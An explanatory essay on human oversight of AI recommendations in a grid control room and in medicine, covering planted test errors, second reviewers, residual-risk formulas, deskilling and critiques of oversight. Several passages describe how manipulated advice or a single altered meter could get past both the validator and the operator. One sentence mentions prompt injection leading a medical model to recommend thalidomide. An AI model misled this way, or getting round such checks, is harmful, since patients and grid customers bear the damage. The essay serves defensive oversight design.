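People are more likely to miss things simply because they are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people missed about 10% of targets when these were common and 30% to 40% when they were rare, although the task was otherwise the same. Radiologists and airport security officers show a similar pattern. Feedback after every case can increase the misses, because people who are repeatedly told that there was nothing to find come to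 expect nothing.

Airports test screeners with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners learn straight away that the threat was fictional and whether they caught it. The system also records each screener's hit rate, the share of planted threats found. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that, under EU rules, many airports send screeners with too low a hit rate for more training, and they can't return to screening until they pass a test.

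At the European airport in that study, screeners found 88% of the planted threats. This may overstate how many real ones they would find, because screeners can score well by learning to recognise clumsy insertions without getting better at finding guns. When 51 professional screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats inserted among loose items in a tray and 8% for those inserted in bags.

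Planted targets can improve the detection of real ones, at least in the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which students looked for a letter T among Ls. Ts normally appeared in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with planted Ts, along with feedback, to 250 ordinary ones raised the share to 25%. The students then found more of the unplanted Ts, with no significant rise in false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from expecting more targets, not from the feedback.

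The benefit didn't extend to other kinds of target. When students had to look for both Ts and Os but the planted targets were all Ts, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. This is a serious limit for security, because if a utility plants only faulty breaker records, its operators may become good at spotting only those, and an attacker can attack something else.

Some evidence also comes from professionals. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites studies of baggage screeners and of cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer. Short bursts of cases with frequent targets and feedback made both groups more willing to report a target and better at telling targets from harmless items. The effect wears off within a few dozen cases.

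Nobody in these studies planted errors in an AI's advice to keep operators alert, and rejecting a recommendation is a different task from finding a gun. If 20 of its 1,000 recommendations a year were wrong, the utility would have to plant about 307 more to raise the share of wrong advice to 25%, which would take 26 hours of work a year at five minutes each. With that many cases, the utility could measure its operators' catch rate to within five percentage points in about 15 months instead of more than 18 years, but only for planted errors.

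A planted bomb image is harmless, but an operator might carry out a planted switching step, so the control system would have to intercept the command. The utility would surely not run such tests during a storm, so operators would get their practice on quiet days. They might also start to treat strange advice as a probable test, which would be dangerous during an attack.

### A second reviewer

A second person can catch what the first one missed, unless both miss it for the same reason. If the grid operator lets eight of the 20 wrong recommendations through and a second reviewer independently catches 60% of those, about three remain. If the second reviewer catches only 20%, because the ones that got through are the plausible ones, more than six remain. If the errors come from a false breaker record that both people see on the same screen, the second reviewer catches none of them.

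Laboratory results are mixed on whether working in pairs helps people find rare targets. According to Chen and Howe, in one set of experiments, when one member of a pair missed a rare target, the other tended to miss it too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts in the same research to reduce such misses, including having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets reduced misses, but they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues cite a later study in which a second reader helped, but they note that the extra staff may cost too much.

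Chen and Howe tested whether the second reader's time would be better spent on planted cases. Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian screening programme, has two radiologists read each mammogram and calls in a third if they disagree. The researchers imitated this with volunteers who looked for letters in one experiment and fuzzy discs resembling tumours in another. In the alternative arrangement, which kept the workload the same, one person read each image but also read many planted ones, raising the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With the tumour-like discs, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with a target from those without. They advised against a clinical trial.

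A second reviewer is more useful if they have different information from the first. While the grid operator studies the diagram, a colleague could telephone the field crew about the breaker. Alternatively, the colleague could see the line readings but not the AI's recommendation, so that any agreement comes from an independent judgment. Either arrangement needs a qualified person who is free within fourteen minutes and a rule for what happens if the two reviewers disagree.

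Reviewers can also work on different timescales. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework in which an operator checks single outputs, an expert reviews borderline cases and developers follow the system's behaviour over weeks. The developers could spot patterns that no single operator sees, but the framework is a proposal, not an experimental result.

### Who took part in the tests

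None of these tests took place in a power control room, and those with professionals mostly used written or simulated cases.

| Evidence | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tested with professionals | Benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating | Scores rose by 7.6 points; the effect of wrong ratings is unknown |
| | Step-by-step explanations | Accuracy rose, but radiologists followed wrong answers about as often as with a bare answer |
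| | Evidence of patient outcomes | Physicians didn't use it to correct the AI's labels |
| | Bursts of frequent targets with feedback | Detection of rare targets improved for a few dozen cases |
| Tested only with lay participants | Arguments for both answers | Accuracy improved when the AI was wrong, but not significantly overall |
| | Research questions written by the AI | No benefit |
| | Planted targets spread through the work | Detection improved, but only for the kinds planted |
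| | A second reader of the same images | Mixed |
| Recommended, but not isolated in any of these studies | Judging before seeing the advice | People may rely less on the AI, whether it is right or wrong |
| | Training staff to consult separate readings | Depends on having a separate reading and using it to test the advice |
| | Reviewers with different information or tasks | Should reduce shared errors, at the cost of more staff |

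## What risk remains when the checks are combined

Some wrong recommendations will get past both the validator and the operator. If an AI makes N recommendations in a year, the expected number that lead to harm is

harmful actions = N × p × (1 − v) × (1 − h)

where p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, v is the validator's catch rate, and h is the operator's catch rate on the errors that passed the validator. The formula leaves out omission errors, such as the overheating of line C.

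In a hypothetical example, an AI makes 10,000 recommendations a year and 1% of them, or 100, are wrong. The validator blocks 80 of these, which leaves 20. If the operator catches 60% of the remaining 20, 8 harmful actions still go ahead. If the operator catches 30%, 14 do.

The 30% may be the right figure even for an operator who scored 60% in a test. The errors that a validator misses often look plausible, so people may miss them too. Suppose the operator would catch 67.5% of the 80 errors that the validator blocks and 30% of the 20 that it lets through. In a test on all 100, the operator would catch

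80 × 67.5% + 20 × 30% = 60

The operator's skill at catching the 80 errors that the validator stops adds nothing, because those errors never get through. A utility that put the operator's 60% catch rate into the formula would expect 8 harmful actions and get 14. It should test operators on errors that got past the validator, but it would have only 20 of those a year even if it discovered every one.

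A validator and a person can also catch different errors. The validator is good at arithmetic that people can't do in their heads, and a person may easily spot what it misses, such as advice to cut off 5,000 households when one switching step would be enough.

The validator also flags some sound advice. If it flags 2% of the 9,900 sound recommendations, it raises 198 false alarms along with the 80 correct warnings, so 71% of its 278 flags are false. The formula assumes that flagged advice stays blocked. If the display instead shows it with a warning, and the operator dismisses one correct warning in ten, another 8 wrong recommendations go ahead, which doubles the harm in the better of the two cases.

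### Faults that defeat several checks at once

A common-cause failure puts a floor under the number of harmful actions. Suppose that 5 of the 100 errors come from a false breaker record that the AI, the validator and the operator's simulator all use, so that neither check catches them. The validator still blocks 80 of the other 95 errors, and the operator catches 60% of the remaining 15:

15 × 40% + 5 = 11

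Five harmful actions would remain even if the validator caught all of the other 95. A third and fourth check that read the same record wouldn't change that number.

The checks can also share a wrong assumption even when every reading is correct. Suppose a repair has reduced line B's capacity from 400 MW to 340 MW, but nobody has updated the recorded limit. The AI, the validator and the operator all expect the switching step to load line B to 352 MW, and all consider that safe. The meter at the far end, which exposed the false reading in the earlier attack, would not reveal this problem, because the flow reading is correct and the limit is wrong.

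In a safety analysis, engineers list the ways a system could cause harm. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models this work mathematically and includes the blind spots that analysts share. In one example, three engineers and an AI search for hazards separately. Each engineer finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. If their misses were independent, the group would overlook about one hazard in 850. Siddique instead assumes that all four share a blind spot covering 12% of the hazards, so together they find only 88%. A fourth engineer with the same blind spot would make almost no difference.

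### When an AI drafts the safety analysis

A hazard that is missing from the safety analysis may also be missing from every later check, because engineers use the analysis to decide what the validator tests, which sensors to install and which emergencies operators practise for. Siddique argues that such gaps become more likely when an engineer starts from an AI's draft.

The AI's draft sets the categories the engineer thinks in. For a robot that helps elderly people at home, an AI might list mechanical failures and collisions but not the ways a person with dementia could misread the robot's warnings. The engineer then spends most of the time verifying the listed hazards, and may doubt a new one because the AI didn't list it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule.

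Siddique gives each of these effects a number and multiplies them:

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

The engineer therefore keeps only about 10% of his or her usual ability to find a hazard that the AI missed. If the AI finds 65% of hazards and the engineer would find 85% alone, together they find

65% + 35% × 10% × 85% ≈ 68%

This is 17 percentage points worse than the engineer working without AI. But Siddique chose the four numbers as illustrations, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The 0.3 has the largest effect. It represents an engineer who spends 30% of the time looking for new hazards and so finds 30% as many. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because people tend to find the obvious hazards first.

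The eye-tracking study of breast-screening readers allows a rough comparison. With AI, the readers kept about 55% of their usual ability to find cancers that the AI had missed (39% ÷ 71%). Using 55% instead of 10% in Siddique's formula gives 81%, which is still below 85%, but the loss is much smaller.

Siddique also calculates what share of hazards the AI must find so that starting from its draft does no harm. The paper gives 74%, but its own formula and numbers give about 84%, nearly the share the engineer finds alone.

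In the model, the share of hazards found rises to 90% if the engineer completes an analysis first and then asks the AI what is missing. This improvement follows from the assumptions, since in this version the AI can add hazards but can't persuade the engineer to drop any. Still, this order takes little effort to try, and it leaves at least one analysis that the AI did not influence.

### Why an attacker changes the calculation

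The error rate p covers only accidental errors, so it says little about errors that an attacker chooses.

Suppose that somebody manipulates 10 of the year's 10,000 recommendations so that they pass the validator and look right to the operator. The share of wrong recommendations rises only from 1% to 1.1%, but the number of harmful actions rises from 8 to 18. Manipulated advice therefore needs its own term:

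harmful actions = N × p × (1 − v) × (1 − h) + A × (1 − v′) × (1 − h′)

Here A is the number of manipulated recommendations, and v′ and h′ are the catch rates for those errors. A utility can't estimate any of the three from ordinary operation. A may be zero for years and then ten in one afternoon, and v′ and h′ depend on how much the attacker knows about the checks. The formula also counts all harmful actions equally, although an attacker can wait for the moment when a single wrong action does the most damage.

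The utility can instead work out what someone would have to alter to get a harmful recommendation past every check. In the attack on line B, altering a single meter was enough. This method doesn't produce a probability, but it identifies any single component whose failure, through attack or accident, would defeat all the checks.

### How the operator's catch rate can fall

If h fell from 60% to 45%, the invented example would produce 11 harmful actions instead of 8. The AI and the validator would perform as before, so testing them would not reveal the change.

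One possible reason for such a fall is lost practice. The main evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied 19 Polish endoscopists. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% in the three months before their clinics introduced it to 22.4% in the three months after, when a trial schedule turned it on some days and off on others.

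The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The endoscopists had an average of more than 27 years' experience, and each had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The clinics performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested this increase in workload as a possible explanation.

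The results with AI are another reason for caution. In the second period, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, also below the original 28.4%, though this difference could be due to chance. A loss of unaided skill doesn't easily explain a low rate in procedures that used AI. Busier clinics or patients with fewer adenomas might explain both low rates.

The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues note that the clinics with the highest starting rates fell furthest, possibly because unusually high figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

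Sánchez found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for such a loss in a Norwegian trial and didn't find one. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, they followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped, and measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

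| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced group improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. But the trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. Its margin of error allows for a drop of about five percentage points in the experienced group, nearly as large as the drop in the Polish study. The trial also didn't count small polyps, while the Polish figures include those that were adenomas.

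Both results could be right, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once people stop using AI. A control room that loses its AI for an hour is closer to the Polish case, because its operators normally use it every day.

The Polish case also raises doubts about having operators regularly work without the AI as a remedy. Nearly half of the procedures in the second period were done without AI, so if the AI did cause the drop, that much practice didn't prevent it. The problem may then be attention more than skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI may become less focused and motivated without it.

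### Staffing and fallback

The operator's catch rate can also fall if the utility allows less time for checking. Siddique warns that managers who see AI finish work quickly will tighten the schedule, and may tighten it again because they can't see the lost quality in the result.

Suppose finding a remedy for an overloaded line takes 20 minutes by hand, while checking the AI's remedy takes 5. If a storm causes 12 overloads in an hour, one operator with the AI has just enough time to handle them all. Without the AI, the same work takes four operators. A utility that has reduced its night shift to one person can't go back to manual work when the AI fails, even if that person has lost no skill.

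A storm that overloads power lines may also cut the connection to the AI. A fallback that works in calm weather might therefore fail when the utility needs it.

The lack of a fallback can lower h even while the AI is running. An operator who suspects the AI's advice is wrong, but has no time to find another remedy, may reasonably follow it rather than lose line A. In the records, this looks the same as an error the operator never noticed.

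CISA and its partners advise owners to cover AI failures in their safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. They also suggest asking vendors whether a product can run on site without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud, and specifying in the contract when the owner can switch AI features off. These steps make a fallback possible, but the night shift may still be unable to carry it out. A utility could test this in a simulator by having the usual number of staff handle a storm without the AI.

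Gaube and colleagues describe taking over from a failed AI as the least demanding of three forms of oversight. Catching its errors is harder, and performing better together than either the person or the AI alone is harder still. They add that a person can take over safely only if they already know what is happening. An operator who has spent the shift approving individual recommendations may not know the overall state of the grid.

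### Oversight as an excuse for a poor system

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can make a bad system more acceptable without making it better. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents covering systems such as those that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Green concludes that people generally can't do the checking these policies expect. The policies nevertheless reassure officials and the public, and they shift the blame for errors from those who chose the system to those who operate it.

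Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a facial recognition system misidentified a man. The companies that supplied the technology and the police chief blamed the investigators, yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In another case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a computer-generated risk score as long as it didn't determine the sentence. Green objects that a score can't improve sentencing unless it changes some sentences, and if it does, the court's worries about its errors still apply.

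The residual-risk formula shows how this could happen in a control room. Suppose that a utility would normally insist on an AI with an error rate of 1%, but accepts one with 3% because an operator will review its advice. With the same validator and an operator who catches 60% of the remaining errors, the result is

10,000 × 3% × 20% × 40% = 24 harmful actions

The better AI would have caused only 20 with no operator at all.

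A defender of human oversight can reply that Green's evidence comes mainly from courts, police and welfare offices, where people often have no way to test a prediction. A judge can't know at sentencing whether a defendant will reoffend, but a grid operator can read a second meter. Green also argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one. That is often true of a diagnosis, but checking a line loading against a meter reading is easier than working out a remedy. Where operators have such a check and time to use it, their catch rate can be well above zero.

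Green's cases also show how officials defend systems they have already chosen, but not how many of those systems they would have rejected without the promise of human review.

Green proposes that agencies justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. They could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. For a utility, this would mean measuring h before relying on it. Green doesn't propose removing the human, which in the invented example would raise the number of harmful actions from 8 or 14 to 20.

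If the utility has no measurement of h, it could set it to zero when deciding whether to adopt an AI, and treat any errors the operators catch as a bonus. This would prevent the mistake in the example with the 3% error rate, but it could also exclude useful systems. Cardiologists who worked with AMIE made fewer serious errors than those who worked without it, although AMIE sometimes hallucinated and might not have been acceptable on its own.

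Measuring h isn't enough if operators lack the means to act. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the power. An operator with four minutes and no second meter is in that position, even if the procedure gives them final authority.

### When human overrides lower accuracy

Another objection to human oversight is that people who overrule a more accurate AI will make its results worse. Green also cites several studies in which overrides tended to do more harm than good.

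The diagnostic system that Microsoft presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) seems to strengthen the objection. DoNews, a Chinese technology site, reports in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) that the system correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians who could consult reference materials got about 36% right. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system also scored 80% on a separate set of emergency cases.

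A physician who reviews the system's answers improves on 83% only by correcting more wrong answers than he or she spoils right ones:

17% × c > 83% × s

where c is the share of wrong answers that the physician corrects and s is the share of right answers that the physician replaces with wrong ones. If c is 30%, s must stay below about 6%. At 10%, the physician's review would lower accuracy from 83% to just under 80%.

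The condition is even stricter when errors are rare. In the invented grid example, the operator receives 20 wrong recommendations and 9,702 sound ones, and catches 12 of the wrong ones. If the operator also overruled more than 12 of the sound ones, or about one in 800, and each mistake did as much harm as following a wrong recommendation, the review would do more harm than good. Overruling sound advice will usually do less harm than that, because the operator can often find another remedy in time.

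The Microsoft figures compare the system with physicians, so they don't show what would happen if physicians reviewed its answers. They also come from a simulation, which EconoTimes notes did not establish how patients would fare. A study with real patients at a US medical centre is planned.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how the system handles rare failures. If a type of failure occurs in one case in 1,000, a test with 304 cases has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁴) of not including it. One such failure in the test would lower the score by only a third of a percentage point, however serious the consequences for the patient.

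The 83% is the system's accuracy on the case records in the test, and it may not hold for records that an attacker has altered to mislead the system. A high average accuracy does not protect a pregnant patient when prompt injection leads the model to recommend thalidomide to her.

Microsoft's system has a form of internal review. One underlying model plays five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. DoNews describes a patient with weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve problems and missed the cause. The five-doctor system linked the symptoms to earlier stomach surgery and a diet low in fruit, and a vitamin C test confirmed scurvy.

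That kind of review can correct poor reasoning but can't restore a missing fact. If somebody had deleted the surgery and the diet from the record, all five doctors would have worked without that information. A physician could still have asked the patient about their diet.

Whether an override helps therefore depends largely on what the person knows that the system doesn't. A physician who disagrees with the system after reading the same record is probably more likely to be wrong than the system, at least on cases like those in the test. The physician has a much better reason to overrule it after learning something that isn't in the record, as does a grid operator who has seen a different reading on the far-end meter.

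A utility could ask operators to name the separate reading or report behind each override. Green says researchers should evaluate a stricter version, in which staff must write a justification and get a supervisor's approval. Prior approval could take much of the operator's fourteen minutes, and a ban on overrides without a second reading would stop an experienced operator from acting on a well-founded suspicion. It would probably be better to let the operator act after noting the reason in one line, and have a supervisor review the overrides the next day.
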